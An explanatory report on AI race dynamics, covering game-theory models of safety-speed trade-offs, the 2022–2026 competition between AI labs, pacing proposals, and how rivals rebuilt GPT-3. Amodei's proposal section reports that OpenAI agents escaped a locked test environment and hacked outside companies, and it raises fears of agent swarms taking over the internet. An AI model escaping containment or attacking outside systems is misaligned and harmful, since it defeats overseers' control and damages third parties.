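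Choi and colleagues offer the further explanation that buyers cannot judge what they are buying. They found no correlation between a currency's market value and either how well its developers maintained the code or how much of the code came from Bitcoin. If so, a good copy would struggle to stand out from the bad ones. This explains the large number of poor copies better than it explains Bitcoin's lead, which is more directly explained by its network of users.

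### Mirai

Mirai was a network of hijacked home devices, such as cameras and routers, that its operators used to knock websites offline. It appeared on 1 August 2016, and its code was posted on a hacker forum on 30 September. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, tracked Mirai and its copies until the end of February 2017. They collected more than 1,000 samples of the software and traced the servers that controlled the devices.

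The servers fell into 33 groups with no infrastructure in common, one of which was the original network. There may have been fewer operators than groups, since the researchers could not prove that each group had a different one. Two newer networks overtook the original by mid-October, about two weeks after the release. On 21 October one of them attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix and Twitter.

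The operators competed for the same poorly protected devices. Their software removed rival programs from the devices it took over, and some operators attacked each other directly. Mirai networks attacked 47 of the 484 control servers that the researchers observed.

This competition limited what the release could add. The original network controlled 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016, before its code was public. The total, including copies, briefly reached 600,000 in late November, after one variant gained access to another kind of router. By late February there were dozens of networks, but together they controlled only about 100,000 devices, fewer than the original had alone.

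Improving the code did not ensure success either. The network that attacked Dyn became the largest of the 33 by the researchers' measure, which relied on traffic at a single American internet provider, though there was no sign of development in its software. Another network, whose operators updated its software rapidly, ranked only 19th.

Copying continued after the authorities caught Mirai's developer, as SecurityWeek reported. Joven (2018), in *Mirai Beyond the Aftermath*, counted about 13,000 samples of malicious software for such devices in 2016 and 81,000 in 2018. Mirai's share rose from about 3% in 2016 to between a third and a half over the next two years. Many of the Mirai variants were trivial. Avast's *Hacker creates seven new variants of the Mirai botnet* examined seven made by the same person and found little difference from the original.

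### What the originals kept

| | IBM PC | Bitcoin | Mirai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first copy | 10 months from launch | About 2 years from launch | At most about 2 weeks from the code's release |
| Number of copies | Rumours of 60 or more within a year, later most of the industry | 436 direct derivatives by about 2020 | Up to 32 other networks within 5 months |
| What the original kept | Its brand and patent income, but not its lead | Its users and 58% of the market | Very little |

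The times are not strictly comparable, because Mirai's code was secret for its first two months. They also don't predict how well the original fared. Bitcoin and the IBM PC both had a strong brand and many users, but only IBM's followers could share the original's network. A Compaq could run the programs written for IBM's machine, so its buyers lost almost nothing by switching, while people who bought Litecoin could not spend it at a shop that accepted only Bitcoin. Mirai's creators had no customers to keep, and their skill gave them little protection once beginners could run the same software.

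An AGI would probably be more like the PC than Bitcoin, because its customers would mainly want work done and could switch to any other system that did it as well. Its owner might do better by controlling something that every copy needs, most obviously advanced chips, as Intel did with processors. The supply of chips would also limit how much many copyists could do at once, as did the supply of devices that Mirai's operators fought over.

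The clean-room method would be of limited use for copying an AGI. IBM's BIOS fitted into 8 kilobytes, and one person could write down everything it did. Nobody can write such a specification for a large AI model, whose abilities are in its weights. The method suits the ordinary software around a model much better. Developers have already used AI to rewrite one such program, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, after its code leaked.

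## What game-theory models of an AI race predict

Access to code and methods makes it easier to follow a leader, but rivals also decide how fast to go and how much risk to take. Game theory studies such decisions, where each side's best choice depends on what the others do. It usually predicts a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side can do better by changing only its own.

### Trading safety for speed

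Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which a team can get ahead by cutting precautions. The rules are:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c* between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI.
- That AI succeeds with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
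- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others.

A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A weak team can overtake almost anyone by dropping its precautions if µ is small, but gains little by doing so if µ is large.

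If two teams have µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is, both choose a safety level of 0.5 in equilibrium. If one of them went down to 0.49, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 51%. A win is worth about 0.5 and a loss is worth nothing, so this would raise its expected payoff by about 0.005. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster would be one percentage point higher, which would lower its expected payoff by 0.005. These cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 50%. For any number of teams, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

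If the teams know each other's capabilities, the more capable one wins, but it can only be as careful as its lead allows. Suppose the capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, because at any higher level the other team could win by abandoning nearly all its precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70%. If the capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average lead is a third, so the average risk is two-thirds. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability, and the average risk is again two-thirds.

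The formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more enmity always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. With more teams, the average gap between the best two is smaller. It equals µ/(*n* + 1), which is a third of µ for two teams and a sixth of µ for five.

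The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and one that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. But the teams in the model still know how many rivals they have and how capable those rivals might be. The physicists who feared a German atomic bomb knew neither, and they raced against a project that had already given up. Ignorance in a real race may therefore be more dangerous than the model implies.

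### What sharing does to a race

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) examines what would happen if developers promptly released their source code and published their ideas. They would then differ only in computing power and data, so more of them could build AI close to the frontier and the leader's margin would shrink. This amounts to a lower µ in the model above, and halving µ in the first example raises the risk from 50% to 75%.

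Like Sotala, Bostrom worries that a developer with a narrow lead could not pause for safety without losing it. That would matter most if some of the safety work, perhaps six months of it, could begin only once the rest of the AI was finished. The more developers near the frontier, the more likely at least one would go ahead without that work.

He is less certain that sharing speeds up progress. If a single developer shares more, progress probably does speed up, because others can build on the work without repeating it. But a law or norm that made everyone share could slow progress, since companies would earn less from their discoveries and might spend less on research.

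Sharing could also make developers less hostile to one another, if each expected to benefit from AI even after losing the race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when nobody knows any team's capability, the equilibrium depends on the spread of capability (µ) divided by the enmity between teams (*e*), so the risk would not change if sharing halved both. But Bostrom notes that a developer who can return to secrecy later has not made a credible promise to share the benefits. Early openness may still do little harm, because most of the information would have spread by the final stage anyway.

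Who benefits most from sharing depends on what is scarce. If computing power is the limit, shared algorithms favour whoever can buy the most chips. If one last idea is missing, a small group could take everything the others have published and add that idea.

### Whether more competitors do more research

Economists have studied similar races between companies competing for a patent. In Loury's model (*Market Structure and Innovation*, 1979), a discovery comes earlier when more companies compete, even though each spends less.

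Early models of this kind assumed that a company's past research does not affect its present chance of success, so no company can get ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), dropped that assumption and found that a tiny head start can end the race. In their model, the patent is worth pursuing for one company but not for two. The company that started first will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable whatever its rival does. After that it will never quit, and the follower can only lose money by staying. The follower foresees this and drops out at the beginning.

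Competition returns if the follower has a chance to overtake the leader. This can happen when research has several stages and the follower might finish one first, or when companies learn of each other's progress only after a delay, so the follower can catch up before the leader responds. Companies that are nearly level then compete hard, while those far behind give up.

For AGI, this suggests the leader's closest rivals would keep competing and distant ones might not try. But a patent race is harsher on losers than an AGI race would be, because a patent can stop the second inventor from using the invention. Nothing comparable would stop a second AGI, unless the first developer used its own system to prevent it.

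*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of this research, finds that economic theory makes no single prediction about how competition affects innovation. Much depends on whether inventors can stop others from using their inventions. If they can, companies in competitive markets generally have more reason to innovate than a monopolist, whose new profits would partly replace those it already earns. If others can independently use the same invention, more competitors generally weaken the incentive, because each gets a smaller share of the benefit. AI developers are probably closer to the second situation, since their methods spread easily. Followers who catch up quickly could therefore reduce what the leader is willing to spend on the next advance.

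The best-known evidence that innovation is highest at a moderate level of competition comes from British industry. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) examined the patents of 311 companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it, and took lower profit margins in an industry to mean more competition. Innovation rose with competition until margins fell to about 5% of sales, then declined, forming an upside-down U on a graph. To check that competition was the cause, they looked at changes in competition caused by government policy, such as privatisations and the European single market, and found the same shape.

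Their explanation is that companies at the same technical level innovate to pull ahead of each other, while companies that are behind see little profit in catching up. They also found that the average technological distance between leaders and followers grew with competition, which is evidence against the view that stronger rivalry always shortens the lag. However, none of these industries resembles AI very closely, and low profit margins are not the same as many competitors.

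### More labs, full sharing and a common speed limit

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled a race between AI companies numerically. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to put into making AI more capable. Safety research takes a fixed 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. Going slowly allows more time for safety research, but a catastrophe at any company ruins them all.

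Gan's model takes its main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, arriving early improves a company's chance of commercial leadership but doesn't guarantee it. A company one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins that leadership 55% of the time. If three companies go at full speed, they get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

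| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing companies | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies under the best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule maximises the companies' joint profits and almost halts capability research at first. The companies still finish because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A milder rule, which allows at most a year's delay, would reduce the risk only to 47%.

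The large difference comes from how each side values a month of delay. Gan adds up the monthly risk of catastrophe over the whole period and asks how much of this total an extra month must remove to be worthwhile. Under a common rule, 0.25 percentage points are enough, because the companies lose only a month's return on their money. A racing company requires 8.3 points, which is the sum of three parts:

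- 0.25 points for the same lost return;
- 0.5 points because it ignores the two-thirds of the added danger that falls on its rivals;
- 7.5 points because delay reduces its chance of winning the prize.

The general formula is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of companies, *r* the monthly return, κ the advantage of a month's head start and π the prize's share of the industry's final value. Its value rises with the number of companies, because there are more rivals to take the prize from and each company bears a smaller share of the danger.

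One company slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule for all three. If one company slows to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. Gan also concludes that voluntary safety audits, such as those six companies agreed to at the White House in September 2026, would not slow the race, because they leave each company free to choose its speed.

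In Gan's model, full sharing has the same effect as the common rule. If every company published every discovery immediately, none could get ahead, so none would have a reason to hurry. This seems to conflict with Bostrom's result because the two models treat safety differently. Bostrom's developers can still win a close race by neglecting safety, whereas Gan fixes safety effort. Gan's developers can therefore win only through research, and sharing stops research from giving anyone a lead. Gan also admits that real sharing falls short of this ideal, because companies release their work late and keep some of it private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

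The figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan set κ so that three racing companies would choose the 50% research share, rather than deriving that share. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. The effect of extra companies also depends partly on the assumption that each adds no danger of its own when all companies keep to the same speed. If each does add danger, companies may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan tested.

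### Hidden models and agreements to slow down

Companies might also slow down without a binding rule, if each expected the others to respond to its actions. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate *g*, slower than a company's top speed of 1. While the more capable AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. Unless that happens, a company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

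If the disaster rate is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on two thresholds:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies cannot keep to a safe pace for good, because both would earn more by racing.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and a safe pace are possible equilibria. Each company prefers the safe pace, but slowing down alone does not pay if the other always races.
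- Above (1 − *g*)α, a company gains by slowing down even if the other never does, so endless racing is no longer an equilibrium.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety progress lowers both, which makes restraint easier. Between the thresholds, the threat of a race can sustain an agreement, because each company keeps to the safe pace as long as the other does and races forever if the other stops.

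Secrecy weakens that threat. Suppose a company's models stay hidden for a time *L* before release. A company that breaks the agreement can race for that long without its rival noticing, gaining a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). The rival can then race too, but it cannot catch up because both have the same top speed. The longer the models stay hidden, the larger the lead and the more tempting it is to cheat.

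In their formulas, the smaller the danger, the sooner each company must be able to see what the other is building for an agreement to survive. With the values above, a discount rate of 3, and a disaster rate of 0.9, the agreement survives if models stay hidden for no more than about 0.61 units of time, where one unit is the time a racing company takes to gain one unit of capability. At a disaster rate of 0.6, the limit is about 0.09 units. Above the upper threshold, the agreement can hold however long models stay hidden.

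Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour letting outside evaluators report on internal models. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that knowledge of rivals raises the risk, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to each other. Information about rivals is useful when companies have an agreement to enforce but may be harmful otherwise.

### How much depends on the assumptions

In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner ever builds an AI. If other AGIs soon followed, the model would understate the risk for a given level of safety. In the first example, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5. If both built an AI and their failures were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 75%, not 50%.

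But quick followers would also make first place less valuable, giving developers less reason to cut corners. Gan's model can represent this because losing companies still keep a valuable business. If the prize for leadership is a quarter of the industry's final value instead of half, three racing companies put only 8% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. Developers who expected to be copied might therefore race less hard, unless they thought the first AGI could stop all others.

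The fixed trade-off between safety and speed is also too simple. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion listed under *ai arms race* objects that a team may need some safety for its AI to work at all. Customers want a system that follows instructions, for example, so competition could encourage that kind of safety. Competition would do less to encourage precautions against rare failures, which customers seldom notice. More safety work also doesn't always mean less speed. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5% to 25%, racing companies take computing power from customers and also increase capability research to 75%. The risk falls only to 54%.

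All these models of an AI race also assume that a disaster would hurt every developer, so even a selfish one has some reason to be careful. That reason would be weaker if most of the harm fell on the public. Developers also act on their own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. Fudenberg and Koh find that the threat of a race can sustain a permanent slowdown only if every company prefers the slowdown to racing, so a single company that considered the danger small could be enough to prevent the slowdown.

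## The race between AI companies, 2022 to 2026

The models of an AI race assume that developers speed up when a rival is close. The leading AI companies have had close rivals since the end of 2022, so their conduct helps test that assumption. Rivalry has made some releases earlier and probably shortened safety testing. Its effect on research is harder to establish, because research was already moving fast before the race began and has since sped up for other reasons.

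### ChatGPT and the launch of Bard

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it gained a million users in five days. Within a month, the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". They feared that people would ask a chatbot their questions instead of searching Google, which earned most of its money from search advertising.

Google already had the technology. Its researchers had invented the transformer in 2017, and in May 2021 it had demonstrated its own chatbot, LaMDA. It had let only a limited number of people try LaMDA, partly because people trusted Google for answers, so it had more to lose from a chatbot's mistakes than a start-up did.

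On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. The next day Microsoft presented a version of its search engine, Bing, that used an OpenAI model. An advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in March. Bloomberg reported that an employee who tested it had called it "a pathological liar", and that the head of AI governance had overruled members of her team who judged it was not ready.

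ChatGPT therefore changed Google's willingness to release a chatbot much more than its ability to build one.

### Shorter gaps between releases

Since then, the time between one flagship model and the next has fallen sharply.

| Developer | From | To | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 29 months |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 3 months |
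| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, November 2025 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 1 month |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 15 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2 months |

The table makes the change look larger than it was, because the companies now give new version numbers to smaller improvements. OpenAI also released several important models between GPT-4 and GPT-5 under other names, such as o1 and o3.

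The companies' own statements are better evidence that they watch each other. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the competition and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". In December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a code red and told staff to put ChatGPT ahead of other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the code red had helped but that the model had been in development for months. If so, pressure from Google could have brought the release forward by weeks at most.

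### Less time for testing

Testers had about six months to examine GPT-4 before its release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to examine o3. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it, so a shorter test may still cover a lot. But one person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

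Two companies also changed their safety policies with rivals in mind. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Such policies may matter more than any one hurried test, because they let the least careful company lower the standard for the others.

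The evidence does not tie every lapse to pressure from a rival. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Either haste or ordinary misjudgement could explain that decision.

### Whether the research went faster

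A company can release models sooner without doing research any faster. It can test less, release smaller improvements, or release a model it had been holding back, as Google did with LaMDA.

The long-run trends give little sign that ChatGPT set off faster research. The research group Epoch AI estimated the eight-month halving of the necessary compute from data covering 2012 to 2023, almost all of which predates the race. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in 2025 that the length of the software tasks models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR thought the pace might have increased in 2024, but that was more than a year after ChatGPT's release, and around the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering.

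Even a steady trend can depend on a growing budget, and rivalry has helped to provide one. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors that the risk of spending too little on AI was much greater than the risk of spending too much. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that Meta would rather misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars than be late to superintelligence. By September 2026, technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other AI infrastructure (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Investors had valued Anthropic at just over $60 billion in early 2025, and Basu reports that its leaked share prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. Some of this money would have come without a race, since customers were paying for the products, but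 a company with no rivals would have had less reason to spend so far ahead of its income.

Rivalry has slowed research in other ways. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition as well as safety, so other researchers could not build on them directly. Popular products also use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

The clearest acceleration is recent, and automation seems to be its main cause. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Anthropic had disclosed in June that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Competition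 gives every company a reason to automate its research, but a company without competitors would also want cheaper and faster research.

### Models held back

The companies have not always released models as soon as they could. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and held it back for seven months. It also asked forecasters how the release might affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months would make the race accelerate less, but OpenAI released the model in March 2023.

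In April 2026 Anthropic revealed a model called Claude Mythos but did not release it. According to Axios, Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software. This alarmed the US government enough that it began acting as a gatekeeper for the industry.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The National (2026) pointed out that the White House had regulated Anthropic in this way despite its stated commitment to deregulation.

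These cases show that a leading company can keep a model back for months, and that a government can take one off the market within days of deciding to. They show less about research, because a company can go on developing a model that customers cannot use, and may use it to build the next one. According to Amodei, progress was speeding up at about the time of the June withdrawal.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

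On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence.

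The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Its reason, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, was that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to do it alone.

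OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, it said AI development might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, took up the request in a policy report and recommended that the United States use its existing talks with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and prepare ways to verify that each side follows them.

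### Amodei's first proposal

In September, Amodei went further and called for the companies to slow down, citing the recent acceleration and an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that a similar swarm of more capable but no better behaved agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

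Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when an earlier open letter called for a pause. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about such behaviour. He argues that current models offer plenty to study, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

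His plan has three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

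Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said the second would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, responded favourably to the call. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also backed it, but none of the three promised to slow down when they did so.

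### The White House accord

About two weeks later, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

The accord is one page long. Gan sets out the four layers of control that each company undertakes to create:

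- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. However, it contains no penalties, does not require the companies to publish audit results and sets no limit on speed. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it.

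Among its supporters, Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. It may be a useful check on safety work, depending on how independent the auditors are, but in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

### A speed limit, and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a law and lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

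Anthropic adopted a shorter version itself. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before putting a new frontier model to work on its successor. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days roughly measures how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to do the same.

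Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is trying to shape regulation for its own benefit. The charge has some basis, because a rule that delays every company equally keeps the leader in front, and large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. But the rule would also restrain Anthropic, which has begun to take on some of the burden before any law requires it to. A law could reduce the burden on small companies by applying only above a certain level of computing power or capability.

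A more practical difficulty is that people mean different things by pacing. Leicht wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), two weeks before the second essay, that "no one knows what that means" or how it would work. This lets opponents attack proposals nobody has made and supporters promise benefits no actual rule would bring. Leicht still expects governments to try pacing, and fears they will adopt a bad version if nobody has prepared a better one. A waiting period is at least specific enough to criticise. For example, someone must decide when one model is "much stronger" than another, and whether employees have used the stronger model for research during the wait.

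### The argument from China

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would not slow down too. If American companies stopped for a year and Chinese companies kept working, the American lead would shrink by up to a year, and an authoritarian government might have the most powerful AI. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, and that they now have a substantial advantage in computing power that they should not squander. Amodei rejects a pause partly for this reason. Concern about leadership also shapes government policy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the removal of rules that hinder American leadership among the president's achievements.

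How much the leader would lose by holding back depends on the catch-up time, which is how long it could stop work and still be ahead. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about an eighth of a one-year catch-up time, but most of a two-month one. Amodei wants to protect the lead by keeping export controls on advanced chips while the United States seeks an agreement with China on safety. The two governments have already taken a small step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

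The argument is weaker if Chinese companies partly follow the American ones. A follower that learns from the leader's published methods and released models has less to learn when the leader slows down, so the lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. People can also exaggerate the threat from a rival, as they did with German atomic research and Soviet missiles. But China's AI companies are real competitors, so people today are more likely to misjudge how close they are than whether they are competing at all.

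### A race of the companies' own making

Several of the people who now describe the race as a constraint helped start it. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI with others later that year. Amodei and other OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, which became OpenAI's closest competitor. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and set up xAI the same month.

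Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, accepts Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks nothing about the race is inevitable, because regulation determines which uses of a technology are profitable.

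Amodei writes that a company has more influence on its rivals when it leads, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". His defence is what he calls a race to the top, in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

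That is one executive's account of his own company's influence. The accord partly fits this account, since it called for six companies to accept outside evaluators soon after Anthropic had volunteered to. But a company loses little of its lead by accepting outside evaluation. Slowing down is harder to spread by example, because a rival that doesn't slow down gains ground.

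## GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1: how fast rivals rebuilt them

AI companies have often caught up with a leader by building their own version of its system, without its code or weights. The nearest rival took seven months to match OpenAI's GPT-3, about a year to match GPT-4 and about four months to match o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Most other developers took longer, mainly because they lacked computing power and people who had trained large models.

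### Why people make the same discovery at the same time

Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases. *Social Change*, an early account of Ogburn's theory, attributes them to the materials and ideas that a culture supplies to its inventors. On this view, once those include everything an invention needs, someone is almost bound to make it.

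The sociologist Robert Merton added in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that enough people must be working on the problem. If only a few are, nobody may solve it for a long time. Two years earlier, in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he had called all scientific discoveries "in principle multiples", so that only a discovery made once needs a special explanation. But he admitted that historians know who succeeded and rarely know how many others tried and failed.

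Lists of famous cases also don't show how common such cases are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* estimates from several studies that only 2–3% of scientific papers report a result that another team reached independently. If the chance that somebody else publishes an abandoned idea is a constant 2–3% a year, the idea is more likely than not to remain unpublished after 20 years. Isolated communities can also miss each other's discoveries for decades. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when the Cold War ended and he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such questions.

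These figures are for ordinary ideas, but Clancy thinks independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. AI fits that description well, since the companies read the same papers, buy similar chips and know that a better model is worth a great deal of money.

### GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights. The model was more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2, and could do many tasks given only a few examples. In 2022, Ben Cottier spent about 500 hours studying how other developers came to build similar models. His study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, covers GPT-3 and eight similar models, and draws on public documents and on interviews or emails with about 30 experts.

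DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not announce it for another year. Meta was the first to rebuild GPT-3 itself, in May 2022, after 23 months. Its model, OPT-175B, scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. EleutherAI, an independent research group, had also tried, but only produced a model about a ninth of the size.

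Cottier was 85% confident that every model of this kind built in those two years came from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million, sometimes working with academic or state partners. He knew of no university, very small company or government laboratory that had done it alone.

Computing power was the main obstacle. Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, and that Meta spent $6 million for OPT-175B. Both figures are very uncertain. In a typical project, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the text.

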